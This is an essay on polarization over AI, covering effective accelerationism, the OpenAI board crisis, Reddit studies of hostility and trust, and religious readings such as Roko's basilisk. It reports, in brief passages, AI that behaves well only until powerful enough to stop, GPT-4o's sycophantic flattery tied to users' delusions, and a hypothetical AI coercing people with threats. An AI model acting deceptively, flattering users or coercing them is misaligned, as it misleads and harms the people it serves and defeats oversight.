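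A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defended Jezos against the charge that he would accept a murderous AI, and said the main dispute was whether markets alone keep AI aligned. Companies have a strong reason to build AI that their customers like, but customers would also like the kind of AI Yudkowsky fears, which behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well. Competition therefore helps only if the fault appears while people can still correct it.

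The *Notes* make a value judgement when they urge people to follow the "will of the universe" and spread intelligence, whether or not it is human. Even if physics favours an outcome, people need a separate reason to want it. A reader made this point in reply with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

The *Notes* also dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, arguing that conscious beings would outcompete them. In 1998 Yudkowsky trusted that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right. The accelerationists put the same kind of trust in competition. Bostrom's old objection applies to them too, because a machine can be very good at competing without having anything people would recognise as worth preserving.

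### What e/acc took from the Extropians

A veteran of the Extropian lists writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that e/acc is really about "all the things we used to discuss" there, including nanotechnology, mind uploading and space. E/acc also shares the Extropians' libertarian politics. But many Extropians wanted to become superintelligent themselves. Den Otter, for example, proposed waiting on Mars until he could. The *Notes* express no special attachment to human bodies or human descendants, and compare such an attachment to the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

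Accelerationists reject effective altruists' caution and willingness to let regulators slow a technology down. The two groups are closer on where technology should eventually lead. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* explains that many people who fear a badly designed AGI do so because they want a well-designed one to create a utopia. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both movements as a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

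### A suffix and two insults

Supporters could join by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter names, as the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan did. Jezos told Forbes that anyone who wants to create an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral (Baker-White, 2023, *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*). Accelerationists called their opponents "doomers" and "decels". "Decel" is short for "decelerationist" and, Truthdig presumes, a pun on "incel".

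These labels sort people by the side they are on, which can hide what they believe. Suppose Ann and Ben both give AI a 5% chance of causing extinction. Ann wants mandatory safety tests, while Ben opposes them because he trusts governments even less than AI companies. Cara thinks extinction is a fantasy but wants limits on AI to protect jobs. An accelerationist would call Ann and Cara decels and welcome Ben, even though Ann agrees with Ben about the danger, not with Cara. A profile suffix also makes it more awkward to change one's mind, because the person has to remove it publicly.

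The founders' position was less extreme than the slogans. Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, repeatedly said that they supported work on alignment, but while doing so Bayeslord also said he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". In an informal Twitter poll, accelerationists split about evenly between left and right, which suggests that e/acc was not simply an existing political party renamed.

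The tone hurt the movement. In a Twitter discussion in March 2023, the musician Grimes warned the founders that they were frightening people at non-profits into campaigning for regulation. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fortune (2023), thought that such contempt for the rest of society would turn people against growth. The label eventually came up in Canada's Parliament, where openparliament.ca records a speaker asking, "On effective accelerationism, would you say yes or no?" Ann could not give a useful answer.

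### Andreessen's manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023, gave the movement its most prominent endorsement. Andreessen put Jezos and Bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints". He claimed that a campaign against technology and life had run for six decades under names including "existential risk". He also wrote that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder".

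That last claim needs more than the premise that AI saves lives. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose AI would prevent every one of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 60 million lives. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

Andreessen therefore also has to show that waiting would make AI hardly any safer, but he doesn't try to in the manifesto. Max More's argument about ageing also depends on how much safer waiting would make AI.

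The manifesto also differs from the *Notes* on humanity's place in the future. Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets "pro-human" and says people will always be its masters, while Jezos is content for intelligence to leave humanity behind.

The text is limited evidence of hardening because it shows how one very rich investor, Marc Andreessen, saw the dispute. He says his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, but he also calls those who hold the ideas "captured" and resentful. The text doesn't show that anyone else changed their position, and Andreessen had already embraced e/acc by July. Not all of the criticism came from people who fear extinction. The next day, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) criticized him for ignoring or belittling evidence of social and economic harm.

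### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published in Platformer, reported that two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement. Many people on Twitter concluded that effective altruists had tried to stop the company from moving too fast.

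The evidence for this was mixed. Employees had been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. But Emmett Shear, whom the board chose as interim chief executive, said he had checked before taking the job and that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Columbia Journalism Review described another theory, that infighting on the board was the cause. About 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter telling the directors to resign, and Altman soon returned.

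The EA Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* is the best record of how the crisis felt to effective altruists. An early commenter warned that e/acc would soon stop being a "meme movement", and that effective altruists might now face hostility in a region that had been unusually friendly to them. Others reported an enormous backlash against "decelerationist" types. One speculated that it might even help if effective altruists stopped trying to influence AI companies from the inside and openly opposed the accelerationists.

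The thread is good evidence that some members felt under attack and thought in terms of two sides. It is weaker evidence about Silicon Valley, since people who feel attacked tend to notice the angriest posts. The news was also changing by the hour, and the commenter who gave the early warning withdrew two later claims within days. Press coverage added to the impression of two opposing sides. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* divided the industry into "doomers" and "boomers", though it also mentioned firms such as Microsoft that worried about safety without being so "doomery".

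### The unmasking of Beff Jezos

Two weeks after Altman's dismissal, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer who had founded an AI hardware company, Extropic. Its reporter had compared details that Jezos let slip with public facts about Verdon and found that they matched, and a forensic expert had compared recordings of their voices. Verdon then confirmed it. Forbes said it named him because his influence was growing. He had about 67,000 followers, according to Studio Dirt.

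The unmasking made Verdon more visible. He posted a photograph of himself the next day and was soon giving long interviews under his own name. Readers could also now see that he had a business interest in faster AI. Neither his visibility nor his business interest shows that accelerationists became more hostile to their opponents.

The manifesto, the board crisis and the unmasking all happened within seven weeks, so surveys taken before and after could not separate their effects. Researchers could learn more by tracking the same Twitter accounts each week and counting how often each side replied to, followed or insulted the other. If the board crisis hardened the camps, hostility should jump in the week of 17 November among people who were already arguing in October. If the jump comes from new arrivals, the crisis drew in more partisans but didn't make the existing ones angrier.

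### Can a belief make itself true?

Some accelerationists also object to gloomy forecasts because they believe in "hyperstition", the idea that a story can help bring about what it describes. They may regard a prediction of doom as sabotage, whatever the evidence for it. The term comes from a 1990s group at the University of Warwick co-founded by Nick Land, the philosopher most associated with accelerationism. The investor Joe Lonsdale argues similarly, in his introduction to an interview with Verdon, that societies work towards the stories they tell, and he offers e/acc as the antidote to decades of dystopian science fiction.

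*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces a chatbot's imagery through the online communities that experiment with such systems. In March 2024, Shanahan held two long conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, one mostly about consciousness and the other about the end of the world. He took the opening technique for the first from a LessWrong post and based the second on a prompt by the founder of Nous Research, which calls itself "The AI Accelerator Company". People on supposedly opposite sides were therefore exchanging techniques.

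Shanahan and Singler describe one way hyperstition could work on AI itself. Developers train language models on internet text, and the stories about AI in that text shape the characters a model can play. If people publish many stories about kind machines, later models may play kind machines more readily, and their output may then be used to train the next ones. Some people in these communities nevertheless spread sinister AI-generated text, possibly because they believe a model that knows only benevolent characters will be less capable or might turn malevolent.

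The researchers illustrate hyperstition with a cryptocurrency. In 2024 a chatbot called Terminal of Truths, whose creator had trained it on conversations between copies of Claude, began posting on X about an obscene joke religion. The chatbot said it would keep writing about the religion "until I manifest it into existence". An anonymous user created a coin named after the joke, the chatbot endorsed it, and within little more than a week the coin's market value exceeded $500 million.

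But a coin like that is worth whatever buyers think other buyers will pay, so its value depends almost entirely on belief. Enthusiasm can bring money and engineers to an AI company, which may well speed up AGI, but it can't make a faulty safety method work. The study also interprets two conversations and their cultural background, without surveying or interviewing members of LessWrong or Nous Research about their beliefs.

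One recorded exchange across the divide ended on friendly terms. In April 2024 Holly Elmore, who runs a group campaigning for a pause in AI development, asked on X what Janus, a pseudonymous experimenter close to the accelerationists, was doing with Claude. The replies annoyed her, but after a long discussion she said she had come to like Janus a lot.

### Did e/acc fade or win?

In May 2025, Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* still treated e/acc as an active danger, with Verdon as its leader and "accelerate or die" as its message. By 2026, some observers online were calling the movement mostly dead and said that people on X hardly mentioned it. One explanation is that the e/acc suffix no longer marked someone as a visionary once nearly everyone agreed that AI would change everything, a view that had stood out in 2022. AI had also become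 associated with job losses and mediocre products, which made unqualified optimism harder to keep up.

The rival explanation is that accelerationists got much of what they wanted and no longer needed a slogan. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, several technology executives welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation, and one, Mark Pincus, mentioned effective accelerationism by name. The industry has since funded election campaigns, and r/accelerate still uses the name on Reddit. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) and filed it under "Perennial".

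A fall in use of the suffix fits both explanations. To choose between them, someone could check what the people who displayed it in 2023 now say about regulation. If they still oppose it, they kept the belief after the label faded. Even then, accelerationists didn't necessarily cause the policies they like, because executives had commercial reasons to want light regulation long before e/acc existed.

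### Positions outside the two camps

Ten days after Altman's dismissal, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for "defensive". He wanted people to speed up technologies that protect against attack, such as vaccines and secure software, and to be more careful with technologies that make attack easier or concentrate power. A supporter of d/acc can share Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and still take the risk of extinction seriously. Verdon and Buterin have since debated each other.

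*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists e/acc and d/acc among many identities, including security professionals, open-source developers and libertarians. It is mainly about another supposed divide, between people who worry about present harms such as discrimination and those who worry about extinction. It names nine questions on which people disagree, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether AI companies have too much power. Even if each question had only a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

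People could disagree in that many ways, but they may still cluster in two of the combinations. A survey that asked the same people all nine questions could settle this. If one answer reliably predicted the other eight, the talk of two camps would be accurate. Bristow and colleagues didn't run such a survey, but they think the media exaggerate the conflict, and they point out that people on both the political left and right take uncontrollable AI seriously. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found far more toxic posts in Reddit forums that had taken a side on AI than in general ones.

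## Have Reddit's AI forums polarized?

The toxic posts counted in *Anti-AI in the Wild* are evidence of hostility between groups, but people also call a community polarized when its members' opinions have moved apart. Suppose a forum's members all used to have a P(doom) between 5% and 20%. If half now say 1% and the other half say 60%, their opinions have polarized, even if they discuss the difference politely. If nobody's estimate has changed but the members at 5% have started insulting the members at 20%, only the hostility has grown. Studies of Reddit contain good evidence of hostility in forums that take sides on AI, but very little evidence that opinions have moved apart.

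Opinions can move further apart even while hostility falls. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's launch, liberals on Reddit posted more liberal comments and conservatives posted more conservative ones, but hostility fell. Most of the shift in opinion came from people who had rarely commented before, and their writing showed signs that they were using ChatGPT. The researchers suspect that chatbots' tendency to agree with people contributed, because AI-assisted replies tended to share the politics of the comments they answered. The study covers party politics rather than opinions about AI, but it shows that measuring hostility alone would have made Reddit seem to be getting less polarized.

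In both senses, polarization is also a change over time. A forum can be bitterly divided from its first day without having polarized, so data from a single point in time can't show whether it has.

### Emotional language in technology forums

In the first large study, *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) at the University of Rochester collected 33,912 comments posted in 388 subreddits between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. They searched for terms such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "AI", then used software to group the comments by topic. The largest group, with 1,488 comments, was about whether AI is conscious or intelligent. Another 745 comments were about art and 581 were about job automation. They also had ChatGPT label each comment as positive, neutral or negative.

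The study is best known for finding that technology forums were more polarized than other forums. In the University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI—the tech community or the general public?*, Jiebo Luo, who led the research, says the technology community's opinions were more often strongly positive or negative. He thinks this is because its members know more about the subject, and he compares them to two insiders who disagree: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who is pessimistic, and Sam Altman, who is more optimistic.

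The researchers measured something narrower, the use of emotional words. They used a program called LIWC, which counts words from a set dictionary, on 18,764 comments from the ten busiest forums, seven of which they classed as technology forums. Comments in the technology forums contained more words for both positive and negative emotions than those in the other three. If the results are percentages of all words, as LIWC's normally are, the differences were 0.056 and 0.102 percentage points, or about one extra positive word in every 1,800 and one extra negative word in every 1,000. The difference in positive words was significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the three thresholds the researchers used.

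A forum can express more positive and more negative emotion without splitting into two camps. For example, if everyone in one forum finds AI both thrilling and alarming, they might each use one happy word and one angry word per hundred. In another forum, half the members might use one happy word per hundred and no angry ones, while the other half do the reverse. The first forum would score twice as high on both emotions, even though only the second is divided. To find camps, the researchers would have had to check whether individual members consistently leaned one way.

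The choice of forums matters too. The three "non-tech" forums were r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets (for stock trading) and r/slatestarcodex (for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex). Their users don't represent the general public well. On the technology side, r/singularity supplied 44% of the comments, and r/aiwars, a forum for arguing about AI, supplied another 8%.

The study found no significant difference in the use of words about interpersonal conflict, so it isn't evidence of greater hostility either. It also treated the six months as a single period, so it can't show whether anything changed during that time.

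In the study, positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity, but the reverse was true on r/Futurology, where people were more interested in AI's effects on society. A negative comment isn't necessarily a fearful one, though. One of the study's examples of negativity is a comment that GPT-4 understands nothing and that AI is "just another marketing buzzword". The program would presumably also label a prediction of human extinction as negative, even though the two commenters would disagree about the danger.

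### Trust and distrust since 2022

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), a Drexel University study, covered a longer period. It analyzed 230,576 posts made in 39 subreddits between ChatGPT's release and June 2025. The researchers defined trust as a willingness to rely on AI with positive expectations, and distrust as active suspicion of it. Five people recruited online read each of 2,690 posts, and the researchers kept the 2,227 on which at least three agreed. They used these posts to choose a language model, GPT-5.1, to label the full set. It labelled 31% of posts as trust, 26% as distrust, 41% as neither and 1% as both.

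These figures measure opinion, not hostility. The reported shares of posts expressing trust and distrust rose and fell, whereas growing polarization should have increased both and left fewer neutral posts. Trust stayed at roughly 30–35% in most months and distrust at roughly 20–30%. Trust rose in mid-2023, after the releases of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, and distrust jumped around OpenAI's developer conference late that year. This is some evidence against steady polarization, but the labels don't record how strongly people felt, so mild critics could have become furious without changing the totals.

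The 1% of posts that expressed both trust and distrust could suggest a divided community in which hardly anyone sees two sides. But the model was bad at recognizing mixed feelings. In a test, it found only 15% of the posts that people had labelled as mixed, and half of the posts it called mixed were really something else. A rough correction is

2,962 posts labelled as mixed × 0.50 / 0.15 ≈ 9,900,

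or about 4% of all posts. Even this is uncertain, because the test contained only about 13 mixed posts. The researchers had also thrown out the posts their readers couldn't agree on, which may well have included a lot of ambivalent ones.

It's also uncertain whether trust is more common than distrust. Among the posts that people labelled by hand, 44% expressed distrust and 36% expressed trust. The researchers call this sample representative, so it's unclear why trust was more common in the full collection.

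Most of this distrust has little to do with AI risk as LessWrong discusses it. In one example, a user complains that GPT-4 no longer follows simple instructions. In Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, published in August 2026, Aria Pessianzadeh says people were mainly asking, "Does it work? Is it accurate? Can I rely on it?" Unreliability came up in 56,257 posts, while the rarest reason for distrust, a belief that AI has harmful or malicious intent, came up in 10,303. Even that category is a poor match for the fear of superintelligence, since someone with a high P(doom) may be frightened precisely because they trust AI's competence completely.

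The researchers also used a model to classify each post's writer by type. Trust was more common than distrust among software developers, academics and business leaders, while distrust was more common among AI ethicists, journalists and people classed as the general public. Ordinary users of AI, the largest group, were about evenly divided. All of them chose to post in AI forums, so national polls are a much better guide to public opinion.

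### Hostility in forums that take sides

Yage Zhang and colleagues measured hostility directly in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (November 2026). They collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, made between 30 November 2022 and 15 June 2026. Twenty-one of the subreddits exist to support, oppose or debate AI. The other four are general AI forums: r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/ArtificialInteligence and r/singularity.

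The researchers counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that was likely to make someone leave the discussion. Strong criticism of AI or of a company didn't count unless it became insulting. Three of the researchers labelled 766 posts by hand, and the team used the language model that best matched their labels to label the rest. In the forums devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general forums.

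| Forums | Toxic posts | Whom or what the toxic posts attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 35.6% | Opponents of AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI (15) | 29.1% | Supporters of AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed (2) | 24.7% | Both sides about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| General (4) | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The model's mistakes don't explain the gap. Among the posts the researchers labelled themselves, 105 of 382 from the partisan forums were toxic (27.5%), compared with 7 of 384 from the general ones (1.8%).

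The targets of toxic posts are the best evidence of hostility between groups. In general forums, these posts mostly attacked a product or the company that makes it. In pro-AI forums, they mostly insulted people for opposing AI. Targets varied more among the anti-AI forums. Toxic posts in the three largest mainly attacked AI's supporters, but in r/clankers, whose name is a derogatory word for AI systems, 84.1% attacked the machines.

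The table's toxicity figure for pro-AI posts mostly reflects one forum, r/DefendingAIArt, so it does not show that AI's supporters are ruder than its opponents. That forum supplied 94.3% of the pro-AI posts, and 37.2% of its posts were toxic, compared with 9.8% in the other three pro-AI forums together. When the researchers treated each forum as one observation, they found no significant difference in toxicity between the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed groups.

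### More fights, but not much nastier ones

Over the three and a half years the study covers, the toxic share of posts in the partisan forums rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and then levelled off. The number of toxic posts rose from about 30 a month to well over a thousand, mostly because the forums grew from 124 usable posts in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. In March 2025, when OpenAI released a new image generator and people used it to imitate Studio Ghibli's animation, posts in these forums more than doubled, but the toxic share hardly changed.

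Someone who follows these forums may see far more hostility than they did three years ago, but that does not mean the typical participant has become much angrier.

The comparison with general forums needs more care. The researchers picked the 21 partisan forums because people go there to take a side or argue, so high hostility is unsurprising. If the most combative members of r/singularity moved to r/aiwars, r/singularity would become more civil and r/aiwars more hostile, even if nobody behaved differently.

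Moderation could also widen the gap. Before their analysis, the researchers discarded posts whose text or author had disappeared from Reddit. These made up 31% of posts in the general forums but 8% in the partisan ones. Users delete their own posts for many reasons, and moderators remove a lot of spam. But if many of the missing posts were rude, the share of toxic posts written in the general forums was higher than the measured 4.4%.

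The study also leaves out comments, where much of the arguing on Reddit takes place, and posts with no text beyond the title. About half of the posts in the partisan forums were of this kind, often with an image or a link, so the true level of hostility could be higher or lower than 30%.

Each side has also tried to keep the other out. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI forum announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. In 2026 a member of a pro-AI forum asked why the forum didn't have a bot to ban members of anti-AI forums. Some users called for coordinated voting or reported their opponents to Reddit's administrators. Bans make each forum's opinions more uniform even if they don't change anyone's mind.

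### Mostly about art

Many of the partisan forums are about AI art, as names like r/ArtistHate, r/Ai_art_is_not_art, r/DefendingAIArt and r/aislop show. Their members argue over whether AI-generated pictures are art, whether companies may scrape artists' work to train their models, and whether illustrators will lose their jobs. The researchers didn't sort posts by subject, so the exact share about art is unknown. But r/AIDangers, the forum whose name comes closest to LessWrong's concerns, accounted for only 1,467 of the 64,776 partisan posts they analyzed, or about 2%.

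The study therefore provides little evidence about the dispute between accelerationists and people who fear superintelligence. Zhang and colleagues considered r/ControlProblem and r/Futurology but left them out because they didn't count either as a broad forum about AI. r/accelerate wasn't among the 74 forums they considered. r/singularity, where many members argue about superintelligence, is on the calm side of the comparison.

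Art forums that weren't set up to argue about AI had similar trouble. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) looked at comments accusing someone of posting an AI-generated image. In forums that banned such images, 39% of these comments were negative in tone in early 2023, and 6% were positive. By the end of the year, the negative share had grown, both there and in forums without a ban. Ill feeling did increase, but people can be angry about AI-generated art without ever having thought about superintelligence.

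The general forums are also calm partly because of what people discuss there. r/ChatGPT supplied 57% of the general posts in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, and people mostly go there to talk about a product. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, examined 137,154 posts from that forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts on existential threats never reached 2% of the total, and predictions about future AI fell from 5.6% to 1.7%. Among requests for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT or wanting guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it wasn't working properly grew from 17% to 32%.

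Dai and colleagues point out that people post what they think is worth posting, so r/ChatGPT's users may still worry about the future.

### How r/singularity outgrew its founders

r/Futurology reached a mass audience first. In 2014 Reddit made it a default forum, which meant that new accounts were subscribed to it automatically. Many of its readers had never gone looking for a forum about the future, and this may be one reason why its discussions dwell on jobs and other everyday effects of technology.

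r/singularity stayed small for much longer. According to The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, it gained only about 5,000 members a year from 2015 to 2017 and 42,000 in 2021. Then it gained 1.6 million in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and 1.8 million in 2024. Growth has since slowed to a few hundred thousand a year, and the forum now has about 4 million members.

The index's figures for 2013 to 2021 add up to about 129,000, and it has no figure for 2022. Even if all those early members are still subscribed, they make up only about 3% of the forum. Almost any change in the forum's average mood since 2021 could therefore be due to changes in who belongs to it, rather than to members changing their minds.

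Some evidence suggests that the mood did change. In the Rochester study, r/singularity leaned positive in the first half of 2023. In early 2025 Convolutions, a LessWrong member, wrote that r/singularity had become much more "safety-pilled" than six months earlier, meaning that more people there took the dangers of AI seriously. That is one person's impression, from an argument about a campaigner who was posting memes about AI risk on half a dozen AI forums. The memes often got good scores, which could mean that they were persuading people, but another participant pointed out that readers who disliked them might have left. A few very active posters can also change what everyone sees on a forum without changing what most members believe.

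Researchers could do much better with the forum's old posts by using the method in a study of Reddit discussions about universal basic income. *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse* (2023) calculated what the average opinion would have been if only the mix of subtopics had changed, and then if only people's stances on each subtopic had changed. The first estimate had a correlation of 0.13 with the actual average opinion, and the second had a correlation of 0.98. The study made similar comparisons for groups of users and for different forums, and again found that changes within the groups explained more than changes in their relative sizes.

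The same method could be applied to r/singularity by grouping people by the year they first posted and checking whether those who arrived before 2022 also became more worried. The forum's yearly prediction threads, where members predict dates for AGI and the singularity, would be a good place to start because some people have taken part more than once.

### r/accelerate and its bans

Some enthusiasts wanted a more hopeful forum. Latin Times (2025) describes r/accelerate as a pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to more sceptical forums such as r/singularity and r/Futurology. The subreddit shares its outlook with effective accelerationism (e/acc).

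A new forum like this can make a community look more polarized than it is. If a forum has 1,000 members, 600 of them hopeful about AI, and 300 of the hopeful ones leave to start their own, the old forum goes from 60% hopeful to 43%, and the new one is 100% hopeful. The two forums now have very different averages, but no one has changed their opinion. The separation may still matter later, since people who hear only from those who agree with them have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

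In 2025 r/accelerate's moderators announced that they had been quietly banning users who believed they had made some incredible discovery, created a god or become one. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reported that they had removed over 100 such users. One moderator blamed chatbots, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery). According to Latin Times, members called these users "Neural Howlround" posters, after a self-published paper about feedback loops in AI.

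The moderators had some reason to blame the chatbots. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Dai and colleagues found that posts on r/ChatGPT about emotional attachment to the chatbot and using it for mental health support began rising soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Most of the people posting were presumably not delusional, but those r/accelerate banned may have been extreme cases of the same trend.

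The figure of 100 comes from the moderators, who could not diagnose anyone. Still, their decision shows that a forum that looks forward to superintelligence let members expect a godlike AI soon but not claim to have already met one.

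## Are these beliefs best explained as religion, ideology or expertise?

Several scholars have argued in detail that awaiting a godlike AI resembles religion. Others think the beliefs form a political ideology that suits rich technologists, and still others attribute them to an expert community with its own ways of deciding what is true. More than one of these explanations could be partly right. All three are about why people hold the beliefs, which is separate from whether the beliefs are correct.

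### Old apocalypses and new ones

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, built the religious explanation mainly on popular science books about robots and AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of living there in purified bodies. He finds all three in the modern books, whose writers resent the limits of the body, look forward to a virtual world, and expect to enter it by copying their minds into machines, which would also make them immortal.

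The inventor Ray Kurzweil fits this description best. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that he started from the exponential improvement of computer chips, extended the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence, and called the Singularity humanity's "destiny". He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

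Geraci also claims, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, that people believe in transcendent machines because apocalyptic ideas from Judaism and Christianity pervade Western cultures. If so, programmers raised in those cultures should find the idea more convincing than equally skilled programmers raised elsewhere, even if they are all atheists. On LessWrong's 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered the question about religious views had none, but only about 30% came from families without religion. Most respondents could therefore have picked up apocalyptic ideas at home, but so could most Americans who never joined LessWrong.

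The anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day transhumanist conference of about 60 people in Britain and read LessWrong without posting. She describes the mood at the conference as "existential hope". One speaker wanted technology to phase out suffering and told the young academics present that writing journal articles was not enough. When Singler suggested that the group's search for an ultimate "good" sounded like talk of a deity, the members strongly denied it.

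LessWrong is her example of "existential despair", the expectation that machines will dominate humanity and make life bad. She argues that both moods grow out of anxiety and, like prophecy, come with a call to action. Her main evidence of despair on LessWrong is a single episode from 2010.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might punish people for not helping to create it. The argument relied on a decision theory that Yudkowsky had proposed for games like the following one.

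Two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or betray. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Betrayal pays more whatever the other player does, so under standard decision theory each player should betray. But someone playing against an exact copy of themselves knows that both will choose alike, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Under Yudkowsky's theory, players should take this link into account and cooperate, even though neither choice causes the other.

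Roko extended the idea across time, according to LessWrong's account, *Roko's Basilisk*. If a woman today can predict exactly how a future AI will behave, and sees that it will punish everyone who failed to help it, she has a reason to help before it exists. A benevolent AI would want people to build it as early as possible, so it might adopt this policy towards anyone who knew about existential risks but did not give all their spare income to reducing them. The most likely victims would be people who had thought about the argument, since they could best predict the AI. Reading the post might therefore put someone in danger, which is why the argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

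Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way, and he did not want anyone to obey one. He meant this conclusion as a criticism of Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". When another member said that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

Members found several flaws in the argument. Once the AI exists, it can't change the past, so torturing people would waste resources. It would do better if people believed its threat and it never followed through. No human can predict a superintelligence in nearly as much detail as the argument requires. And a blackmailer has no reason to threaten someone who firmly ignores all blackmail.

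Yudkowsky made some of these points himself, in a furious reply that called the post "STUPID". He then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the subject for several years. Roko had mentioned that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had worried that someone might repair it and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it.

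The ban made the basilisk famous. A few months later an anonymous editor at RationalWiki, a site that criticizes what it considers pseudoscience, wrote that LessWrong's members really believed in an idea too horrible to discuss. The ban kept members from explaining on their own site what Roko had argued or why they rejected it, so RationalWiki remained the main source for years. It also ranked high in Google's results, a member recalls in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama?* (2022), so journalists who looked up LessWrong kept finding and repeating the story. In 2014 Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The following year the musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a video.

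It is unclear how many members were ever frightened. *Roko's Basilisk* quotes one regular, Gwern, as saying that only a few took the idea very seriously. That account is LessWrong's defence of itself, and at least one reader wrote at the time that the post had seemed dangerous to them. But one man decided to delete the post, so its deletion is poor evidence of what everyone else believed.

### How much a resemblance proves

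Singler (2017), in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, calls the episode implicit religion, meaning that people who scorned religion were retelling a religious story. Her title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely God is to exist. The basilisk replaces the hope of heaven with the threat of endless punishment, and some members noticed the similarity. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* goes further and treats Roko as a literal example of religious belief. But Roko wanted to prevent such an AI from being created, which is hard to reconcile with worshipping it.

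The usual case for worrying about AI doesn't work like Pascal's wager. Pascal needed an infinite reward because he allowed the probability to be tiny. For someone with a P(doom) of 10%, the expected loss is

0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million lives,

which would justify a great deal of effort without any infinities. What that person does need is good evidence for the 10%, and comparing the belief with Christianity neither supplies this evidence nor takes it away. An astronomer who announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth is also predicting fire from heaven and telling people to act before it is too late. Other astronomers would check the orbit.

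In the Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot sets the doomers' scenario beside a list of dates on which people expected the world to end. The list is a good reason to distrust the feeling of living in the last days. It is weaker evidence about AI, because such a list can only contain failed predictions, since nobody would survive to record a correct one.

The religious pattern may also fit too easily. The writers Geraci discusses expect paradise, whereas Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone, without sparing a faithful few. If hope and despair both count as signs of religion, it is hard to think of a strong opinion about superintelligence that wouldn't. According to *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, Bostrom rejects the religious label because many transhumanists have scientific or philosophical expertise. That argument is no better,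 because plenty of scientists are religious.

### The TESCREAL thesis

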